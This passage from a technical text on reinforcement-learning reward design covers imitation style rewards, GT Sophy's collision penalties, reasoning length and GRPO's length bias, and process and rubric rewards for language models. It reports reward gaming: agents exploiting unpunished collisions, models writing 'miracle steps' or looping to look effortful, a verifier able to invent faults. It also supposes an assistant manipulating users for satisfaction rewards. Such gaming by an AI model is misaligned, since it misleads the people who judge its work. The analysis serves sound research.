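$$r^S = \max\big(0,\ 1-0.25\,(D-1)^2\big).$$

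A movement that passes for a recording earns a reward of 1, one that the discriminator scores as ambiguous ($D=0$) earns 0.75, and one that it confidently rejects earns 0. As the character improves, the discriminator keeps training on the character's new movements and learns to detect subtler differences from the recordings.

The discriminator isn't given the task, so the same recordings can guide a character walking to a target or dribbling a ball. The character also doesn't have to copy any one recording from start to finish. Peng and colleagues report that characters learned to cross obstacle courses by combining running, jumping and rolling from different recordings.

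Weighting the task and style rewards equally lets a character sacrifice much of the task for style. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, a character that moves perfectly but ignores the task earns as much as one that completes it in a style the discriminator always rejects. This does little harm when the recordings suit the task, because the character can earn both rewards at once. It could matter more if the recordings showed only slow walking and the task required a sprint.

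Researchers disagree about whether imitation also makes movement efficient. Peng and colleagues note that natural motion implicitly has properties such as safety and energy efficiency. Fu and colleagues object that reference motions may look realistic without being efficient for a particular robot. The answer probably depends on how closely the robot's body resembles the one in the recordings. A dog's trot reflects the dog's weight and strength, and a robot with heavier legs might save energy by moving differently. A penalty on energy use is therefore the more direct choice for a robot with a limited battery, while a style reward suits a film character whose appearance matters most.

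### Smoothness as a limit

For some qualities, a designer can rule out bad movements instead of penalising them. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Time-optimized Path Tracking with or without Sensory Feedback*, trained robots to follow a given path quickly without exceeding limits on each joint's speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Every tenth of a second, the program calculates the range of accelerations that respects all the limits. The neural network picks a point in this range by outputting a number from −1 to 1. If the range is −2 to 6, an output of 0 gives an acceleration of 2. No output can break the limits, even at the start of training, so the designer doesn't need to choose a weight for smoothness in the reward.

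Speed and accuracy compete in the reward. At each step the robot earns more for moving further along the path and less for straying from it, and in some tasks it earns a reward for balancing a ball on a plate. All these rewards are zero or positive, and dropping the ball ends the episode, so a robot that drops it misses the reward it could still have earned.

A limit of this kind gives the robot no incentive to move more smoothly than the limit requires. It also works only for qualities that the program can check before the robot moves, such as jerk, and not for whether a manoeuvre will seem unfair to another driver.

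### Fair driving in Gran Turismo

Fairness was the main difficulty for the designers of Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), Sony's program for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, started with a reward for progress around the track and penalties for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing grip. In time trials on one track, adding the off-track penalty cut the agents' average time from 115.07 to 114.47 seconds and raised the share of laps driven within the boundaries from 90% to 98%.

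Rewarding progress alone did not teach GT Sophy to win races. It could collect large rewards by following a fast opponent without risking an overtake. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. Because gains and losses cancel, GT Sophy could not build up reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking, unlike the bicycle in the earlier example, which collected reward by riding in circles.

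Passing makes collisions more likely, and racing rules on collisions are vague. Human judges, called stewards, tolerate some accidental contact and use context to decide who was to blame. The game signals to the program that two cars have touched, but not whether either driver deserves a penalty.

Wurman and colleagues first tried to penalise GT Sophy for collisions according to blame. As they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged its driving much too aggressive. One plausible reason is that any model of blame misses some collisions that a steward would punish. If it misses half of them, a risky pass carries only half the intended expected penalty, and the program can learn which kinds of contact go unpunished.

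For the final races, GT Sophy's developers used a cruder rule that penalised it for every collision, whoever caused it, and added an extra penalty for contact that was probably unacceptable. They then trained versions with parts of this penalty removed and raced them in teams of four against the final version. These versions were notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards found them much too unsportsmanlike. The rule is unfair to GT Sophy because it sometimes penalises it for another driver's mistake, but it also ensures that GT Sophy can't hit another car without a penalty. The comparison tested only weaker penalties, so it doesn't show how large the penalty could become before GT Sophy stopped trying to pass.

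Excessive caution was also a problem. GT Sophy lost to human drivers when it first faced them in team races, in July 2021. It sometimes got penalties for reckless driving, and at other times it gave way unnecessarily.

GT Sophy's training opponents affected how it drove around other cars as much as the penalties did. It became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent. Racing only against copies of itself also prepared it poorly for humans, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier before a difficult corner. A program that hasn't been trained for this hits the car from behind. Wurman and colleagues settled on a mixture of earlier versions of GT Sophy and the built-in drivers.

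In the October 2021 rematch, GT Sophy's team beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers by 104 points to 52. GT Sophy also had a larger neural network by then, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more sportsmanlike driving.

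## Length of reasoning in language models rewarded for the answer

A language model's route to an answer is the reasoning it writes first, and the easiest feature of that reasoning to measure is its length. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes time and computing power. An outcome reward ignores both, so a correct answer earns 1 whether the model wrote 300 tokens of reasoning or 30,000. Developers could discount the reward for every token of delay, as some do for the rounds of a research agent. But Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, note that the common practice with language models is to set the discount factor, γ, to 1, which means delay does not reduce the reward.

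The maze robot was also free to take longer than necessary, but its wandering served no purpose. A language model that writes more may find an answer it would otherwise have missed. Reasoning can grow longer during training because the extra length raises accuracy, because the reward does not penalize unnecessary length, or because the training algorithm favours long answers.

### How length grew in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

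DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer as its accuracy rose. The developers counted how often the model used ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and *DeepSeek-R1* reports a five- to sevenfold increase by the end of training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

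At training step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Answer length and accuracy both jumped, which is good evidence that some of the extra length was useful. Before the change, answers that ran past the limit were presumably cut off before they reached a result.

Some of the added reasoning was probably unnecessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. After that early rise, longer reasoning could have improved accuracy on the easy problems only slightly. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the report, say that the finished DeepSeek-R1 uses fewer tokens on simple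 tasks than on complex ones, but acknowledge that it still overthinks some simple questions.

### When longer reasoning helps

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that each problem has a best length of reasoning, beyond which DeepSeek-R1's performance declines. It also finds that the model can't adjust the length of its reasoning.

Long answers are often wrong. Fatemi and colleagues measured the length of answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On 500 MATH problems, its correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers 11,519. Hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so this doesn't show that length causes mistakes.

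A more informative test is to change the length and see whether accuracy changes too. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes adding a reward for longer responses while training models to answer questions about images. The responses grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

Outward signs of careful thought are also unreliable. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in the output of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

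### Why surplus length survives

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right after 1,000 tokens, and another 5,000 tokens of checking would raise this to 95.1%. The checking raises the expected reward from 0.950 to 0.951, with no penalty for the extra tokens, so training favours it. Few users would pay six times as much for one more correct answer in a thousand. If the checking never changes the answer, the long and short versions earn the same reward, and the length depends on incidental details of training.

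When short and long responses earn the same outcome reward, length can grow, but nothing in the reward makes it grow, and sometimes it shrinks. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three rewards for a model that answers questions about sound. With an outcome reward alone, response length fell almost to zero. Adding a reward for the reasoning steps and a penalty on length kept length stable. With the reasoning reward but no length penalty, responses grew without limit.

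The collapse probably happened because the model could answer many of the questions about as well without written reasoning. Responses also became much shorter early in training in the image experiments, while accuracy improved. So rewarding answers doesn't always lengthen responses the way it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The effect on length depends on whether the problems need long reasoning, and on what the algorithm does when they don't.

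### The length bias in GRPO

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In the earlier example, with 4 correct answers out of 16, it gives each correct answer a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In its standard form, it then averages over the tokens of each answer. Leaving out a safeguard against large updates, each token of answer $i$ gets the weight

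$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|},$$

where $A_i$ is the answer's weight and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens.

Liu and colleagues point out that the division by answer length shouldn't be there. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. To increase the expected reward, an algorithm should give every token the full weight of its answer, however long the answer is. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. It also stops dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra influence to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

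The table shows the weight on each token. The corrected version uses 1,000 as the constant. Only comparisons within a column matter, because developers can rescale all the weights together.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | −0.0058 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.00058 | −0.00025 |
| Correct | 100 | +0.0173 | +0.00075 |
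| Correct | 1,000 | +0.0017 | +0.00075 |

A model that can't solve a problem might guess after 100 tokens, or write "wait" and ramble for 1,000. Both responses earn 0, but GRPO discourages the token that starts the short one ten times as strongly as the token that starts the long one, so the model's failures tend to get longer. Among correct answers, GRPO reinforces short ones more strongly.

The effect on average length is less clear. The 12 wrong answers have a total weight of −6.9 and the 4 correct ones +6.9, and the two totals cancel whatever the share of correct answers in a group. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point and concludes that the bias is not very significant in GRPO but is stronger in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of whole answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues instead that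 hard training questions, which produce more wrong answers, make answers longer until the model can solve most of those questions.

Liu and colleagues tested the correction on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on MATH questions with an outcome reward. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and the corrected algorithm. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, but the correction largely prevented this. On five mathematics benchmarks, the correction made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Length still rose at first under the corrected algorithm, so the bias explains only part of the growth.

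Other experiments support this reading. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated some of its experiments with the corrected algorithm and found the same trends in performance, so its accuracy results did not depend on the bias.

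It is uncertain whether the bias lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a unit and doesn't divide by its length, but the code may have differed from the formula. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula also has no such division, and found that all five divided by response length.

### When no answer earns more than another

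Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu's explanation is incomplete, because a longer answer has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by. These effects cancel in the total, so both wrong answers in the table have the same total weight. But the long answer's total should be ten times larger, so the division still favours long wrong answers. Fatemi and colleagues' own result for two correct answers also depends on the ratio of their lengths, which comes from the same division.

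They add another mechanism that doesn't need the division. The model ends an answer by producing a token that marks the end. GRPO makes every token in a wrong answer less likely, including the end marker, so the model becomes more likely to continue from that point. After a correct answer, it becomes more likely to stop there.

PPO has a length bias of its own. It passes the final reward back through the answer, and the credit fades by a factor λ with each token. At the usual setting of λ = 0.95, the last token gets full credit or blame, the one before it 95%, and so on. The total can't exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20 times the final amount. Averaged over $T$ tokens, this is about

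$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $R$ is the reward minus what the value network expected near the end. If $R$ is −0.5, the average is −0.1 for an answer of 100 tokens and −0.01 for one of 1,000. A longer wrong answer dilutes the blame.

Fatemi and colleagues tested this on four olympiad problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. Every answer earned a reward of −0.5, regardless of length. The answers still grew longer, and the average penalty that PPO was minimising fell as they did.

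They also ran GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems and got the opposite result, with answers quickly shrinking to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, GRPO gives them all a weight of zero, leaving only a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. The answers probably shrank because short ones incur less of this penalty. In both experiments, long and short answers earned the same reward, and the length depended on the algorithm.

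Developers may choose these settings for reasons other than reasoning length. DeepSeek-AI found that PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO on MATH, and that λ = 1 nearly closed the gap. Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping λ below 1 because λ = 1 makes training noisy on long answers. On their analysis, λ = 1 also removes most of PPO's bias toward long failures, so a setting chosen for accuracy or stability can also change the length of the reasoning.

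### Shorter answers without a length penalty

If training lengthens reasoning after wrong answers and shortens it after correct ones, a developer can shorten the reasoning by choosing easier problems. Fatemi and colleagues propose training first on hard problems and then on a few that the model solves at least occasionally. In a preliminary test, they trained on three sets of four competition problems, which the model initially solved 38%, 25% and 16% of the time. Accuracy rose and length fell in every set, under both PPO and GRPO. The result for the 16% set counts against the claim that hard questions lengthen answers until the model solves most of them, though four problems is a very small set.

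For the main experiment, they took two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and gave them further PPO training on just eight MATH problems.

| Benchmark | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% to 81.0% | 4,842 to 1,965 | 92.9% to 90.3% | 3,718 to 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% to 30.0% | 12,104 to 6,752 | 53.3% to 51.7% | 10,510 to 6,632 |
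| AMC 2023 | 70.6% to 69.4% | 7,847 to 2,936 | 89.4% to 88.1% | 5,674 to 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% to 53.1% | 2,597 to 821 | 50.7% to 58.1% | 1,093 to 701 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the smaller model's answers became 54% shorter and the larger model's 40% shorter. Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained or improved, and average accuracy rose slightly. But both models lost 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks and improved only on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Training penalised answers without a final result in a box, so learning to format answers properly may explain that improvement much more than brevity does.

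The AIME losses could be due to chance, since the test has only 30 problems and the researchers sampled four answers to each. The MATH-500 loss is less likely to be due to chance because it rests on 2,000 answers per model. Still, these models cut about 40% or more of their tokens on the mathematics benchmarks and lost little accuracy, which suggests that much of the original length was unnecessary.

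Shortening the reasoning also unexpectedly made the model's accuracy less dependent on random sampling. Models usually pick each token partly at random. Without this randomness, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.3% to 70%, while the model with shortened reasoning scored 81% either way.

### Penalties relative to other answers

Correcting the algorithm or changing the problems does not add a penalty for using more tokens. A developer who wants shorter reasoning can add one to the reward, but a fixed length that is more than enough for arithmetic may be far too short for an olympiad problem. Many methods therefore compare the length of each answer with the lengths of the model's other answers to the same question.

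*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a typical formula. A wrong answer gets no length reward, and a correct answer of $n$ tokens gets

$$-k\,\frac{n-\bar n}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar n$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct answers to that question. The factor $k$ depends on the difficulty of the question, so that the pressure falls mainly on simple ones. Suppose $k = 0.1$ and the correct answers have 400, 600 and 800 tokens. They receive about +0.12, 0 and −0.12 on top of the reward for being correct.

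*Learning When to Stop* (2025), which trains a model to reason in internal states instead of words, centres its length penalty on zero so that the adjustments for length cancel out within a group of answers. If the model shortens all its correct answers together, the group's total reward doesn't change, and only better accuracy can raise it. This removes the group-level incentive to trade accuracy for brevity, though a short correct answer still earns more than a long one.

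Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences, as it did with the discount for research agents. If the correct answers had 590, 600 and 610 tokens, they would again receive +0.12, 0 and −0.12, so the pressure to shorten stays just as strong when little excess length is left. The search agents trained with OTC-PO were also judged against a moving standard, and they almost stopped using their tools. A penalty of this kind needs something else to limit it, such as the accuracy lost when answers become too short.

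The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes AutoThink, a method in which the reward falls with length for correct answers and rises with length for wrong ones, to encourage the model to explore more when it is failing. GRPO's length bias also favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, but unintentionally.

### Target lengths

Users differ in how long they are willing to wait, so a developer may prefer to leave the length to them. LCPO, the method that Aggarwal and Welleck used to train a model called L1, puts the desired length into the prompt, with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens. As the survey describes it, the reward depends both on the answer and on how well the length matches the request. A simple reward of this kind is

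$$W - a\,|n-n^*|,$$

where $W$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $n^*$ is the requested length and $a$ sets the price of missing it. With $a = 0.0001$, an answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short loses 0.1.

This teaches the model to control the length of its reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 lacked. It also lets users choose the trade-off for each question instead of having it fixed in training, so the same model can answer a casual question briefly and spend longer on a proof. But the formula penalises answers that are too short or too long, so a model that solves an easy problem in 200 tokens has to pad its reasoning if the user asked for 2,000. A developer who wants a maximum length can penalise only the tokens above it.

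### FrogNano's free allowance

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) penalize only the tokens beyond a set threshold. FrogNano is a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware. It reads a software project, edits the code and runs commands, and succeeds if the project then passes a set of hidden tests. Over five rounds of training, the researchers generated new tasks to suit the agent's current ability.

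The reasoning grew longer from round to round, which made training more expensive. Versions that wrote very long reasoning also improved less with further training. From the third round on, a completed successful run that used $n$ tokens therefore earned

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n\le N\\ 1-\alpha\ln(n/N) & \text{if } n>N,\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. The count includes everything the agent writes but not the output of its tools. The penalty is success-gated, so a failed run earns 0 whatever its length. A run that passes the tests but hits a limit on time, turns or length earns 0.5.

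Because the penalty is logarithmic, each doubling of length lowers the reward by the same amount. With α = 0.1, a run of $2N$ tokens earns 0.93, one of $4N$ earns 0.86 and one of $16N$ earns 0.72. A linear penalty that subtracted the same amount for the first doubling would put the run of $16N$ tokens below zero, and the agent would do better to fail. With the logarithmic penalty, a successful run would have to reach about 22,000 times the allowance before it earned no more than a failed one.

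Kim and colleagues also discard any group in which every run succeeds or every run fails, whatever their lengths. Otherwise, in a group where every run succeeds, a small penalty could count as heavily against the long runs as failure, as with the speed bonus in *CrossEnv*. In a group with two successes of $N$ tokens, two of $4N$ and four failures, the weights at α = 0.1 are about +1.14, +0.85 and −0.99, so training reinforces both kinds of success, and the short kind slightly more.

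The table shows how the agent performed on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Tokens written per problem | Steps per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 |
| Round 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 |
| Round 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 |
| Round 3, first with the penalty | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 |
| Round 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 |
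| Round 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 |

In the third round, the agent wrote about a fifth less and solved more problems. The tasks also changed, so the table alone can't show the penalty's effect. Kim and colleagues also compared training with and without the penalty, and report that it limited token growth without noticeably reducing performance. Length rose again in the last two rounds despite the penalty. By the fifth round, the tasks were harder and the agent had twice as many turns and twice as much room, so some of the extra length may have been useful.

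The number of steps nearly doubled between the third and fifth rounds. The penalty doesn't directly depend on the number of steps, so an agent can write little at each step and still take many steps. FrogNano had also almost stopped combining several tool calls in one step, and so needed more steps. Kim and colleagues later trained a version on successful runs chosen partly because they combined tool calls. That version used about a third fewer steps and solved about two percentage points fewer problems.

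### What shortening can cost

A length penalty is most likely to reduce accuracy on hard problems. Fatemi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that each problem needs a minimum number of tokens, below which accuracy drops sharply. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hard problem in 1,000 tokens and a 50% chance in 8,000, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the penalty is 0.00005 per token. If the penalty applies to every answer, the expected reward is $0.20-0.05=0.15$ for the short attempt and $0.50-0.40=0.10$ for the long one, so the model learns to make the short attempt even though it is less likely to be correct. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the expected rewards are 0.19 and 0.30, which favors the long attempt.

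*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) combines this kind of gating with a length penalty that depends on difficulty. Extra tokens reduce the reward for a correct answer a lot on an easy problem but only a little on a hard one. The method relies on an accurate measure of difficulty, because if it misclassifies a hard problem as easy, it penalises the reasoning that the problem needs.

Developers should report accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, because a benchmark made up mostly of easy problems may show a large drop in tokens and almost no drop in average accuracy, even if accuracy on hard problems has fallen. They should also track answer length during training, since the collapses to fewer than 80 tokens and to almost no reasoning happened without any explicit penalty on length.

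Shortened reasoning may also be harder for people to read. A length penalty rewards removing any token the model doesn't need, including those in a definition or connecting sentence that only a reader needs. DeepSeek-AI had to add a reward for consistent language, which makes reasoning more readable, because correct answers didn't depend on it. But Fatemi and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contains a good deal of repetition and irrelevant material, and removing that would help readers. Token counts and accuracy can't show which kind of text a penalty removes. Researchers could test the effect on readers directly by planting errors in long and shortened versions of the same reasoning and comparing how often people find them.

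## Sound steps and usable work: rewarding the process in language models

Even a short answer can rest on bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model trained on schoolchildren's word problems. In the problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every 2 days. The model correctly found that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. An outcome reward gives this full marks because the answer is right, but the explanation would confuse a pupil.

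Similarly, a program may pass its tests and still need half an hour of repairs before anyone would want to use it. A reward based only on the final outcome omits both valid reasoning and usable code. These qualities are harder to add to the reward than length because a person or a model has to judge them, whereas length can be measured by counting tokens.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right final answer. In the process version, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Annotators then checked every step of each model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly.

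The first two rows of the table show models that answered by majority vote among 96 solutions. In the other rows, a second network, called a reward model, helped choose the answer. It was trained to predict from a solution's steps whether the final answer would be right.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |
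| Outcome, with reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process, with reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Outcome, also trained to satisfy the reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two models got about the same number of answers right, but faulty reasoning was nearly twice as common in the outcome-trained one. The reasoning figures are noisy, ranging from 7.9% to 31.7% for the outcome model and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the process model, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find a mistake.

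This comparison also changes more than the feedback, because the process model had thousands of human solutions to learn from. A cleaner test is to train the process model further on final answers. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while faulty reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The outcome reward therefore had little effect on the reasoning, which is roughly what we would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on it.

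The reward model in the last row of the table learned only from final answers, yet its predictions surprisingly agreed more often with human judgements of the steps (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the network than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. An assistant rewarded for satisfying users might do better by manipulating them, so a good outcome would be weaker evidence of a good process.

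### From step labels to a reward

A process reward needs a score for each step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. They used 9,856 of these labels to train a network to score steps, usually called a process reward model. During training, the language model generated 96 versions of the next step, the process reward model selected the best, and the language model continued from there until it reached an answer. The language model then learned to imitate these solutions. Its final error rates were 12.9% for answers and 3.8% for reasoning.

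Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023) trained a much larger step judge at OpenAI, using 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They scored each solution by multiplying the judge's probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but lowering one step to 0.3 reduces it to 0.25. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the judge picked a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. It did better than a judge trained on final answers, by a margin that grew with the number of solutions.

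Lightman and colleagues used the judge only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and they graded the selections by final answer. Their result, which researchers often cite in favour of process rewards, therefore shows that a step judge is good at finding right answers, but the experiment did not test whether rewarding steps teaches a model to reason well.

To turn the judge into a reward, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of its probability:

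$$r_t = \log q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the judge's probability that step $t$ is correct. Without a discount, these rewards add up to the logarithm of Lightman's product, so the model earns most for a solution that the judge considers correct throughout. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the formula also acts as a step cost. Ten steps at 0.98 earn −0.20 in total and forty earn −0.81, so the model has a reason to merge steps even when a reader would prefer them separate.

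Rewarding steps does not always add the quality that an outcome reward omits. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as revealing the reward at each step, and outcome supervision as revealing only the total. Under these definitions, both train the model toward the same goal, and process supervision only shows sooner where the model went wrong.

The same question arises with automatic labels. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several methods, including Math-Shepherd, that label steps by Monte Carlo estimation. A program completes the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If "2 days in a day" leads to 12 every time, the step gets a perfect label. Such labels cost less than human labels and can speed up learning, but they measure the chance of success, which the outcome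 reward already measures. A network trained on them may still learn to recognise valid steps, as Uesato's reward model did, but this is not guaranteed.

### Rubrics against miracle steps

The best evidence that the reward matters comes from experiments that change only the reward. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model twice with the same settings. One version received an outcome reward. For the other, a small judge model scored the whole solution against a rubric, a checklist for that problem. A rubric might require the solver to check that a number isn't zero before dividing by it.

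The table counts flawed solutions that still reached the right answer.

| Flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step: the right result appears without a derivation | 175 | 50 |
| Ignoring the conditions under which an operation is valid | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption that happens to hold | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last kind of flaw became more common, probably because fuller derivations leave more room for harmless slips. Accuracy also improved. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the outcome-trained model found a correct and soundly argued solution for 26.7% of the problems, and the rubric-trained model did so for 62.6%.

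Miracle steps seem to come partly from memory. Mang and colleagues made the outcome-trained model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. A model that can recall the answer earns the same outcome reward whether or not its written steps are sound. The researchers note that the link to memory is only a correlation.

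Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the judge, and decided which finished solutions were sound. The experiment therefore relies heavily on one model, although human checks found Gemini accurate and found no bias towards the rubric-trained version. The experiment can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from Gemini. Of the correct answers that the judge scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% still had flawed reasoning.

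Mang and colleagues also tested commercial models on 32 problems that their outcome-trained model had only ever answered correctly through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 gave flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The defect therefore occurs in leading models from 2025, but these results don't establish that outcome rewards caused it, because nobody trained a second version of GPT-5 with a different reward for comparison.

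### Scoring one step at a time

One score for a whole solution still reinforces its bad steps along with its good ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right.

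Their method ties each rubric item to the step it concerns. Suppose a rubric has four recommended points, worth +0.2 each, and two known pitfalls, worth −0.5 each. The model writes four solutions, two of them correct. In one correct solution, step 3 makes a recommended point but also falls into a pitfall, so the step scores −0.3. Step 3 in each of the other three solutions scores +0.2. The method then scores each step relative to the group, as DeepSeek-R1's training did with whole answers, which gives the flawed step −1.73 and the others +0.58.

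The correct answer by itself gives every token in the solution a weight of +1. The tokens of the flawed step therefore end up at −0.73, and the steps on which the four solutions don't differ stay at +1. Training makes the flawed step less likely and still reinforces the rest. One weakness is that the method compares steps by number, and the third step of one solution may serve quite a different purpose from the third step of another.

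On AIME 2025, the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The method also reduced looping, a side effect of rubric rewards in which the model keeps rewriting and rechecking its work. An existing method that gives the whole solution one rubric score had taught the model to do this because visible effort scored well, and 48.1% of its solutions fell into such loops. Scoring steps separately reduced this to 26.5%. Xie and colleagues argue that their formula removes the incentive to loop because it keeps the rubric separate from the score for the answer, but the remaining loops suggest that it removes only part of that incentive.

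### Judging proofs

A proof often has no final answer to check, so a grader has to judge its steps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to give a proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor gaps, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. Experts had marked a set of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its mark was to theirs.

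This reward did not depend on whether the faults the verifier reported were real, so the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right mark and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real and justified the mark, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second judge's score. The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its marks stayed the same. However, the second judge also measured that quality, so part of the gain could reflect errors it fails to detect.

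The model that writes the proofs must also assess them, and honesty counts towards its reward:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m.$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's mark for the proof, $s'$ is the mark the model gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. With $m = 1$, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
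| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Complete | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

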